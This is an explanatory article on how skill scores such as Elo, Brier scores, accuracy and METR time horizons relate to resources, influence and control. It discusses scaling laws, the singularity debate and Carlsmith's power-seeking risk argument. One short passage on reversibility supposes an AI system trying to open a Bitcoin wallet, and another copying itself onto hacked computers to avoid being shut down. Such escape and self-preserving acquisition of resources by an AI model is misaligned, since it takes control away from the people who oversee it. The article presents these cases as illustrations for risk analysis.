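# How measures of skill such as Elo and accuracy relate to real-world power

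## What do skill scores measure, and what is meant by power?

A skill score is a number that sums up how well a person, team or machine performs at some task. Chess federations rate players in Elo points, forecasting tournaments grade probability estimates with the Brier score, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) report the percentage of test questions a system answers correctly, or the length of the tasks it can finish. Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants. The relation between skill scores and power matters because many claims about advanced AI gaining money, influence or control of society are based on scores above the human level.

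Chess shows that skill does not automatically bring power. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten rated the chess engine Stockfish at about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero, then new, at perhaps 3500. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Yet chess engines own and govern nothing, and Felten told a reader that near-perfect machine chess makes very little difference to human existence. The reader replied that a machine as good at administering a country or an economy would make a bigger difference. Another commenter objected that chess and Go have no hidden information or chance and have an obvious winner, and that success at them does not carry over to picking stocks or managing people. All three accepted that the machines play superbly, but they disagreed about what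 a comparable lead would bring in other activities.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, designed his system to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is the average share of the points a player takes, where a draw counts as half a point. An expected score of 0.75 may mean three wins and one loss in every four games, or wins in half the games and draws in the rest.

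| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player | Points taken, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Behind the formula stands the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength and sets the chance of winning at one's own strength divided by the sum of both. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, rescaled so that a tenfold ratio becomes 400 points. (Whether to count progress in ratings or in strengths is a dispute of its own.)

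After an event, the federation multiplies the player's actual score minus the expected score by a constant, K, and adds the result to the old rating. Suppose a player rated 1613 scores 2.5 points in five games, when the formula predicted 2.88. If K is 32, the new rating is 1613 + 32 × (2.5 − 2.88), or about 1601.

The prediction is least reliable for very large leads. The World Chess Federation uses a table that Elo based on the normal curve, which gives a player with a 677-point lead an expected score of 99%, while the formula above gives 98%. The two curves hardly differ for well-matched opponents, but at the extremes a small difference in percentage corresponds to a large difference in rating points, and weaker players have done better than Elo's original curve predicts.

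A rating also has meaning only within the pool of opponents that produced it. In April 2018 the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 from the World Chess Federation and 2473 from the United States federation. Spain's men's football team led one Elo-style world ranking in October 2026 with 2287 points, which would be a typical rating for a candidate master in chess, but the two ratings can't be meaningfully compared. Even the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is only approximate unless both ratings come from a connected set of games.

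### Accuracy, forecasts and task length

Accuracy is the share of answers or steps that are right, and the error rate is the share that are wrong. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, however much skill improves. Felten applied the same measure to chess by asking in what fraction of positions a strong player chooses a move that is not the best available. By his rough arithmetic, a player who errs in 1% of positions and makes fifty moves a game makes one mistake every two games. She draws the other half against a perfect opponent, so she scores at least 25% and is no more than about 200 Elo points below the best possible play. The Elo formula has no maximum rating, but perfect play limits how high a chess player's rating can go.

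Probability forecasts need a different measure, because a forecast of 75% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, used it to grade more than 150,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament launched by a research arm of the US intelligence community. Their version adds the squared differences for all possible answers, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives 75% to one of two possible outcomes scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it occurs and 1.125 if it does not. Many publications count only one side of a yes-or-no question, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1.

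Forecasters get the best average Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports q, the average score on the 0-to-1 version is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when the forecaster reports p exactly. The second term, which is 0.25 for a fair coin, does not depend on the forecaster. A Brier score therefore reflects both the quality of the forecaster and the difficulty of the questions, and two scores are comparable only if the questions were the same or equally hard.

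The time horizon is the newest of these measures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it on the ground that the real-world meaning of benchmark results remained unclear. Their organisation, METR, evaluates advanced AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The AI system then attempts every task several times, and a logistic curve relates its chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

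log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the system's ability and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which the curve crosses one half, where log₂(t) = α/β. The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%.

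AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a time horizon is not how long a system can work unattended. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates also have wide uncertainty ranges. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and since May 2026 its tracker has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

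### What kind of scale a score is

How much we can infer from a change in score depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by which changes to the numbers would leave them just as useful.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Mineralogists rank minerals by hardness, for example, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings convert into each other by multiplying by one constant and adding another, so a rise of ten degrees is the same anywhere on the thermometer, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, weight, duration or a count, has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Only the choice of unit is arbitrary, which *Statistics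 and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates with inches and centimetres.

Elo is at best an interval scale. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2600 is not 30% better than one rated 2000. Equal rating differences correspond to equal expected scores, but they don't necessarily represent equal effort or equal value to anyone. One of Felten's readers went further, arguing that only the ordering of players is real and that any numerical measure of their quality is arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably correct for chess, but maintained that error rates are a natural measure for tasks such as image recognition.

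An error rate of 2% means twice as many mistakes as 1%, but it does not follow that the system is half as skilled. Time horizons have a similar problem, because they are a ratio scale for human labour but a weaker kind of scale for AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with human working time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

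Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme since he proposed it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software were adopting it without addressing the early criticisms. Stevens himself acknowledged that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, even though it breaks his rules. The classification is more useful for checking particular claims, such as "twice as good" or "the same gain again", than for prohibiting arithmetic.

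### Resources, influence and control

Power can mean resources, influence or control, and a lead in skill may bring one without the others. Resources are things an actor can use, such as money, computing hardware, factories, energy, weapons and paid labour. Influence is the ability to change what other people and institutions decide, by persuasion, payment, threat or official authority. Control is the ability to determine outcomes in a way that others cannot reverse.

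Writers on AI risk stress different forms of power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. This is closest to power as resources. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) describe human disempowerment as the loss of control over important decisions or processes.

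A world chess champion earns prize money and some public attention. An elected government has far more money and attention, but voters can dismiss it. Carlsmith uses two cases to show why reversibility matters. A laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but an AI system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers may be very hard to eradicate.

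### From inputs to control

A claim that better AI will mean more power passes through several links, and each needs its own evidence:

inputs → score → result of a task or contest → resources or influence → control

Inputs are computing power, data, money and research effort. Felten noted that in chess, exponential growth in computer speed, together with better algorithms, produced a steady rise of about 50 Elo points a year. The formula above shows that results improve less as an Elo lead grows. A 400-point lead raises the expected score from 50% to 91%, and another 400 points adds only 8 percentage points.

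A large gain in skill can have little practical effect, and a small gain can have a large one. METR observes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. For such work, a rise from 50% to 80% may earn nothing, while a rise from 97% to 99% may make all of it worth automating. METR also warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, since a system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more labour to fix. In an election, a few extra votes can have a large effect, because the winner gets the entire office however narrow the margin.

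Resources can also feed back into the start of the chain, because money buys computing power, which allows more copies of a system to run. Whether resources and influence become control depends on what rivals, courts, voters and armies can still do to prevent it, which is the subject of formal models of conflict.

### The place of skill in the argument about AI risk

Levinstein and Rushing call the basic case for existential risk from AI the "Ur-argument". Its premise about intelligence is that people can build goal-directed systems smarter than humans, and a separate premise about capability covers what such systems could do. Carlsmith's version has six premises, running from the feasibility of certain AI systems to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. In 2021 he put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it above 10%.

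Carlsmith's first premise includes a condition about skill, which he calls "advanced capability". An AI system meets it by outperforming the best humans at certain tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done to a very high standard. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. Chess is not among them, which explains part of the puzzle about chess engines. The system must also be able to make and execute plans, and understand what would happen if it gained power over people. Carlsmith notes that the Go program AlphaGo lacks this understanding because it models only the board.

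The definition specifies the tasks and whom a system must outperform, but not by how much. A system slightly better than the best human strategist meets it, and so does one whose strategies no human could follow. Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise, and that the power a given performance yields can shift dramatically as society and technology change. He deliberately made the standard low enough to include some systems that might pose little threat even in aggregate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) places a looser claim alongside his, that some systems will perform many important tasks "at or above human level", which means the margin could be zero.

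Carlsmith also does not treat a large margin in skill as enough for power. Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He finds this suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. The success of an AI system's bid for power would depend on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own ability. A system that far outperformed the best individual workers might not outperform the best organisations equipped with the best technology, including other AI systems. A skilled future hacker, for example, would face future defences. For claims about power, the best human may therefore be the wrong opponent to compare an AI system with.

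## Should a gain in skill be counted in points, ratios or logarithms?

In January 2018 Ed Felten and his readers disagreed about whether computer chess had improved slowly or explosively. They accepted the same match results but disagreed about which unit to measure improvement in. Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton CITP, is about the singularity, a hypothetical time when machine intelligence "explodes in capability". The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

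Felten questioned this in his second post for Princeton CITP, on 4 January. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, but people's happiness had not grown in proportion. People don't value computing for its own sake, and he thought that efforts to turn it into things they do value, such as better health, all had sharply diminishing returns. His example from AI was chess, where the Elo ratings of programs rose in nearly a straight line over more than 30 years, although computing capacity and algorithms both improved exponentially.

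Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as T log T over a time T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so there is no explosion. Felten said nobody could know whether machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who expected an explosion.

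### Elo and ExpElo

Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten accepted the arithmetic in a reply on the CITP blog four days later. He described an alternative rating, "ExpElo", which is the exponential of a player's Elo rating. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but both give the same prediction for every game. Measured in ExpElo, computer chess improves exponentially. Felten added that, for any measure, exponentiating a linear trend makes it exponential and taking the logarithm of an exponential trend makes it linear.

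Felten therefore asked which unit is the most natural measure of intelligence at the task, and he argued for Elo because it was already customary in chess. Arpad Elo proposed his ratings long before the debate about AI, chess officials adopted them, and the US federation divides players into classes each 200 points wide.

This is a good reason to use Elo for sorting human players. A player at the top of any class should score about 76% against a player at the bottom of it, so the classes are equally wide in terms of expected results. But we can't infer from custom how much an improvement matters. Seismologists also use a logarithmic scale, but a magnitude 8 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.

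Felten granted that Sami Liedes, a reader who held that only the order of players is real, was arguably right about chess. He didn't seem to notice how much this conceded. If only the order is real, the straight line on Felten's graph has no meaning and can't be evidence about machine design.

However, Liedes's claim is too strong, because match results show how often one player beats another as well as how players rank. At the historical rate of about 50 Elo points a year, each year's best program would score about 57% against the previous year's best. That edge stayed about the same for decades while the inputs grew exponentially. Felten and his critics could both accept this description, since it can be stated without ratings.

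### Why linear Elo and exponential strength are the same fact

The link between the two units follows from the formulas for the expected score. If players A and B have Bradley–Terry strengths S_A and S_B, and Elo ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

S_A / (S_A + S_B) = 1 / (1 + S_B/S_A)

in the first system and

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

in the second. The two agree for every pair of players only if S_B/S_A = 10^((R_B − R_A)/400). Taking logarithms gives

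R = 400 log₁₀(S) + constant

The constant is free, as on any interval scale.

Now suppose that Elo rises by c points whenever computing power, C, rises tenfold. Then R = c log₁₀(C) + constant, and substituting this into the equation above gives

S = k × C^(c/400)

where k is another constant. So Elo that is linear in the logarithm of computing is the same thing as strength that grows as a power of computing. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, make this point and note that researchers had sometimes overlooked power laws because they had plotted Elo scores. In these terms, 50 Elo points a year is a 33% annual rise in strength, or a doubling about every 2.4 years.

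Strength has the advantage over other exponential versions of Elo that its ratios are odds. A player with twice an opponent's strength scores two points for every one the opponent scores. But we could instead rate players by the square of their strength and adjust the prediction formula to match. No game result could show that we were wrong, so "twice as good" also depends on a convention.

Felten's formula for machine design has the same problem. If intelligence, I, grows like T log T, it grows barely faster than linearly. The same process measured by the exponential of I grows like T^T, which eventually overtakes every exponential curve. His equation also uses intelligence both as the ability of the designer and as the quality of the design, so it needs a unit that suits both. Chess ratings can't provide one, because a better chess program isn't any better at writing chess programs.

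### What a tenfold increase in computing buys

Felten relied on one graph. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and estimated how much performance rose with each tenfold increase in computing power.

The chess analysis used 31 observations of programs from 1957 to 2019, with computing power measured by the number of positions a program examines per second. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. This is close to the 200 points that IBM's engineers had expected when they planned the hardware for Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov. In Go, based on 104 observations since 1990, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings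 but only 49% in Go.

The other three fields have more practical uses. In US government weather forecasts, the average error in temperatures predicted three days ahead fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing. The error was 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. In protein folding, where programs predict the three-dimensional shape of a molecule, the gain was 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to the true shape. In offshore oil exploration by BP, the share of exploratory wells that found oil rose by 43 percentage points, after adjusting for the easy sites being drilled first.

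Some of these estimates are fragile. The protein result depends on five data points, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues reviewed reported how much computing power they used. The researchers also planned to study four oil companies but dropped three, two for lack of data and one because its records looked unreliable.

The effects of computing and algorithms are also hard to separate, since both improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. They acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing. To show that computing itself improves results, they rely on experiments by engineers in each field. Weather forecasters, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours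 to see whether the forecast gets better.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvements require exponential increases in computing, and they contrast this with the power laws that economists usually assume. For chess and Go, the relationship is also a power law if we measure strength in ratios instead of Elo points. If ten times as much computing adds 242 Elo points, it multiplies strength by 10^(242/400), or about 4, so strength grows as computing to the power of 0.6. The critics were right that strength grows exponentially when computing does, but it grows more slowly than computing.

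The paper also fits power laws directly, by taking logarithms of both performance and computing. For chess this gives an exponent of 0.05, which Thompson and colleagues compare with economists' estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output. The comparison doesn't work for chess, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary and the exponent depends on where it is set. For a program rated near 2000, a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing implies an exponent of about 0.05. Subtracting 1000 points from every rating would double the exponent to about 0.1 without changing how anyone plays.

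A weather forecast's error has a true zero, so the exponent of a power law fitted to it is meaningful. Under that power law, ten times as much computing cuts the three-day error by about 8%. But a logarithmic rule, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by a third of a degree, fits the data about equally well. The power law accounts for 92% of the variation in the measure it predicts, and the logarithmic rule accounts for 94% in its own.

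### Scaling laws in smaller games

Experiments with small games can separate the effect of computing power from that of algorithms, because researchers can train many versions of one system and vary only its size and training. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns by playing against itself, on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. They rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. In both games, playing strength grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.55, and the trend flattened only near perfect play.

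*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how skill at Hex grows with training compute. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training, and played the snapshots against each other. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was perfect.

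| Game | Source | Type of computing | Elo points per tenfold increase | Strength multiplied by | Exponent | Expected score with twice the opponent's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Thompson and colleagues | Positions examined per second | 242 | 4.0 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Go | Thompson and colleagues | Operations per second | 246 | 4.1 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Neumann and Gros | Training | 220 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 59% |
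| Hex | Jones | Training | 500 | 18 | 1.25 | 70% |

The agreement between the first three rows is partly a coincidence, because the chess and Go figures are for computation during play and the others are for computation during training. The two kinds of computation can substitute for each other. Jones found that in Hex, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play.

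Jones said in summary that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros point out that this would correspond to an exponent of 1, while his measured slope implies about 1.3. They couldn't explain why Hex has a much higher exponent than their own games, but suggested that the type of game or the design of the neural networks might be the reason.

The two-thirds figure interested Jones because it matches a very simple model, in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. If A draws C_A numbers and B draws C_B, A wins with probability C_A / (C_A + C_B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with computing in place of strength. A player with twice the computing therefore wins two-thirds of its games. Jones suggested that each Hex player might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing,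 with the better strategy winning, though on his evidence he considered the match no more than serendipity. If the model were right, strength would correspond to a physical quantity, the number of attempts a player makes at finding a good strategy. The exponents of about 0.6 in the other games suggest that the model doesn't hold in general.

Not all games follow a power law. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero on checkers and on Oware, a seed-capturing game. Ratings rose with network size up to a point, but the largest networks played worse than smaller ones. Play had not become perfect, since Oware players trained with different settings reached higher ratings. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions appear unusually often in training. The larger networks became better at judging these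 positions, which matter little, and worse at judging the early ones that decide the game.

### When a claim of diminishing returns has content

Returns diminish when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. According to measurement theory, a claim of diminishing returns is informative about the world only if it stays true under every rescaling that the type of scale permits, or if something people value fixes the unit of output.

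On an ordinal scale, no claim of diminishing returns survives every permitted rescaling. We could relabel each level of skill with the amount of computing needed to reach it, and any rising curve would become a straight line. On an interval scale, a curve that bends downwards still does so after every permitted rescaling. Felten's claim would therefore survive rescaling if Elo were the only legitimate interval scale for chess. But strength makes the same predictions as Elo, and converting Elo to strength changes the shape of the curve.

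Whether returns to computing diminish can depend on how skill is measured. Measured in Elo, they diminish in every game in the table, since each additional 100 points takes a multiple of the computing that the last 100 took. Measured in strength, they still diminish in chess, where ten times the computing gives four times the strength, but they increase in Hex, where it gives eighteen times the strength.

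The second way to pass the test is to ask what someone would pay for. Suppose a sponsor pays a chess programmer for each point the program takes from one particular human champion. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, the programmer needs about 45 times as much computing to gain 400 points. Starting 800 points behind, the program's expected score would rise like this with each 45-fold increase:

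1% → 9% → 50% → 91% → 99%

If a sponsor pays for beating the champion, each doubling of computing brings a larger return than the last until the program is level with the champion, and a smaller one after that. If the sponsor pays for beating the best rival program instead, the returns don't follow this pattern, because the rival improves too. A program with twice the rival's computing scores about 60% of the points whether both are weak or strong, as long as neither is close to perfect.

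Oil exploration comes closest to having a unit that people value in its own right, because a dry well wastes money. Thompson and colleagues give an average cost of $650 million for an offshore well. On their estimate for BP, a tenfold increase in computing would prevent 43 dry wells in every hundred, or about $28 billion of wasted drilling. The returns are logarithmic, and the first few increases would still have been an excellent investment. (The success rate can't pass 100%, so there could not be many of them.)

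### The singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses these data to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. One of his five reasons is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. Citing Thompson and colleagues, he argues that exponential growth in computing has led at best to linear growth in performance on almost any measure. If so, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially.

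Thorstad anticipates the reply that these measures may not track intelligence very well. He invites his opponents to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and writes that nobody has offered a plausible one. For chess and Go, however, Bradley–Terry strength is such a measure, and it is calculated from the same games. METR's time horizon, which appeared the following year, is a more interesting candidate because it has doubled at fairly regular intervals and is measured in human working time. Whether the growth is exponential still depends on the choice of unit. In METR's formula, the horizon is an exponential function of the model's ability, so when the horizon doubles steadily, ability rises linearly.

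He also says that anyone who claims machine intelligence has grown enormously must explain why intelligence in that sense would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines, or why it would bring great power. This demand is harder to meet, and calling a chess program four times as strong does not meet it.

Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. It does sound implausible, but "33 million times more intelligent" only makes sense if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale, and no such scale exists.

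The people he criticises face the same difficulty. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in skill at designing intelligent systems, and he supported this by considering what a 10% increase would do. Without a true zero, a 10% increase in intelligence is undefined, just as it is for Elo.

Thorstad's use of the data does refute the common inference that intelligence must be growing exponentially simply because hardware is, but it doesn't establish that intelligence grows slowly. His other evidence, from drug research, is stronger. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one by the 2000s. Approvals and dollars both have a true zero, so changing the units can't turn this decline into a rise, although one new drug could still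 be worth more than forty old ones.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* assesses criticisms like Thorstad's and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety within a short time. We can judge that weaker claim by what the systems can do, without a general scale of intelligence.

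### Returns to computing and returns to skill

How much skill more computing brings is a separate question from how much power more skill brings. Felten expected diminishing returns in both, but his chess graph is evidence only about the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which implies diminishing returns, but that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop.

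These two statements are consistent. Let intelligence be s = log(C), where C is the amount of computing. If value grows like e^(ks) for some constant k, it grows like C^k, a power law in computing. Returns to computing diminish if k is below 1 and increase if k is above 1. If value grows faster than any such exponential, it eventually grows faster than any fixed power of computing.

Intelligence drops out of the final formula, which relates value directly to computing. This makes Altman's argument easier to check, because we can measure both value and computing without agreeing on a unit for intelligence. But the essay gives no data for the super-exponential claim, and OpenAI depends on the investment that the claim supports.

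By 2026 some writers on AI were defending the logarithmic rule in more detail. They observed that a model's success rate on a given test tends to follow an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms). They took this as a sign that the logarithm is the natural measure of intelligence, and some converted each tenfold increase in effective computing into a fixed number of IQ points.

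A logistic curve of this kind is the Elo formula again, with a test question as the opponent. If p is the chance of success, then

p / (1 − p) = (C/C₀)^α

where C₀ is the amount of computing that gives an even chance and α is the exponent. The odds of success grow as a power of computing, so the logarithm is as much a choice of unit here as it is in chess. Suppose a model goes from 10% to 90% on a question while its effective computing rises tenfold. Its odds improve 81-fold, which implies an exponent of about 1.9, far above the 0.6 for chess. In Elo terms the gain is about 760 points. Anyone who counted in odds would call this sharply increasing returns.

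The rule also assumes that the exponent stays the same far outside the tested range, but it did not in checkers and Oware. The result also depends on the test's design, because scores take longer to rise from 10% to 90% on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. The conversion to IQ further assumes that scores remain meaningful far above the human range. Standard IQ scores describe a person's position among other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average and could not describe a position in any human population.

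The unit of input matters too. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the compute in scaling laws is best understood as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work that leaves out many details of how a real system does it. He gives this as a reason AI progress has remained economically meaningful despite diminishing returns.

According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of chess computers peaked around Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while their Elo ratings kept rising. Ratings rose with the logarithm of computing power throughout, yet programmers were getting more points for less money. That depended on computing becoming steadily cheaper. If prices stopped falling and algorithms did not improve, each further 242 points would require a machine costing about ten times as much as the last.

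## Why is the same gain in accuracy worth little in one task and much in another?

How much a gain in accuracy is worth to a buyer depends on what it changes in the buyer's task. Suppose a system's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%. If it sorts letters and a clerk re-sorts the mistakes, the clerk's work falls from ten letters in a thousand to one. If it must carry out 500 steps in a row without a mistake, its chance of finishing rises from under 1% to 61%. If it competes for a contract on a test of 1,000 questions, against a rival that gets 99.5% right, its chance of winning outright rises from about 7% to about 93%.

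### Where value levels off

In letter sorting, each correct answer is worth the same whether or not the others are correct. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves the clerk 90 corrections per thousand letters. The next tenfold cut in errors saves 9, and the one after that saves less than 1. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and here the value to the buyer stops rising at the same point.

When a task requires only a certain level of skill, gains beyond that level add little value. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) observe that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger engine. They think some dangerous capabilities work similarly. For example, once a model can reliably help a user reproduce a software vulnerability, it may already enable most of the possible harm, and further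 improvement matters much less than who has access to the model.

### Where every step must succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability e, and the failures are independent of one another. The chance that every step succeeds is (1 − e)ⁿ. If we set this equal to the required success rate, q, and take logarithms, we get n ln(1 − e) = ln(q), so

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e)

At 99% accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing one of about 693 steps. If e is the error rate per step and q is the required chance of success, the longest task the system can complete is roughly −ln(q)/e steps when e is small, because ln(1 − e) is then close to −e. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles that length.

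| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 | 99% |

In the last column, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds 53 percentage points, and raising it again to 99.99% adds only 9. A buyer whose task always has 100 steps will eventually have no use for more accuracy. The gains continue only for a buyer who can use longer and longer tasks.

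A job can also take a long time without being a chain of dependent steps. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In METR's example of a genuinely long task, an engineer debugs a complex system, and each fix reveals problems that only make sense in light of earlier attempts.

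Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) bases a theory of production on chains of this kind. The title refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A firm assigns one worker to each of n tasks, and a worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Expected output is proportional to the product of the workers' skills. If every worker has skill a, and we leave out capital, each worker's share of the output is proportional to aⁿ. With ten tasks, workers with a skill of 0.99 therefore earn 2.6 times as much as workers with 0.90.

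Skilled workers also gain most from working with each other. Suppose two workers have a skill of 0.9, two have 0.5, and each firm needs a pair. Pairing workers of equal skill gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Kremer argued that this could help explain why incomes differ so much between countries, and why firms that pay well in one occupation tend to pay well in others. Other theories also fit these facts.

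The value of improving one step therefore depends on how reliable the other steps are. In a ten-step process, raising one step from 90% to 99% adds about 8 percentage points to the success rate if the other nine are each at 99%, but only about 1 point if they are each at 80%.

### Experiments on long chains

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the chained-steps formula to argue that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is. The researchers also tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning, so it tested only whether the model could keep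 carrying out a simple plan.

The first experiments used models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady 99% accuracy on each turn, it would have had an even chance of getting through about 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even those that were just as good on the first turn, so a test of single steps would have missed most of this difference.

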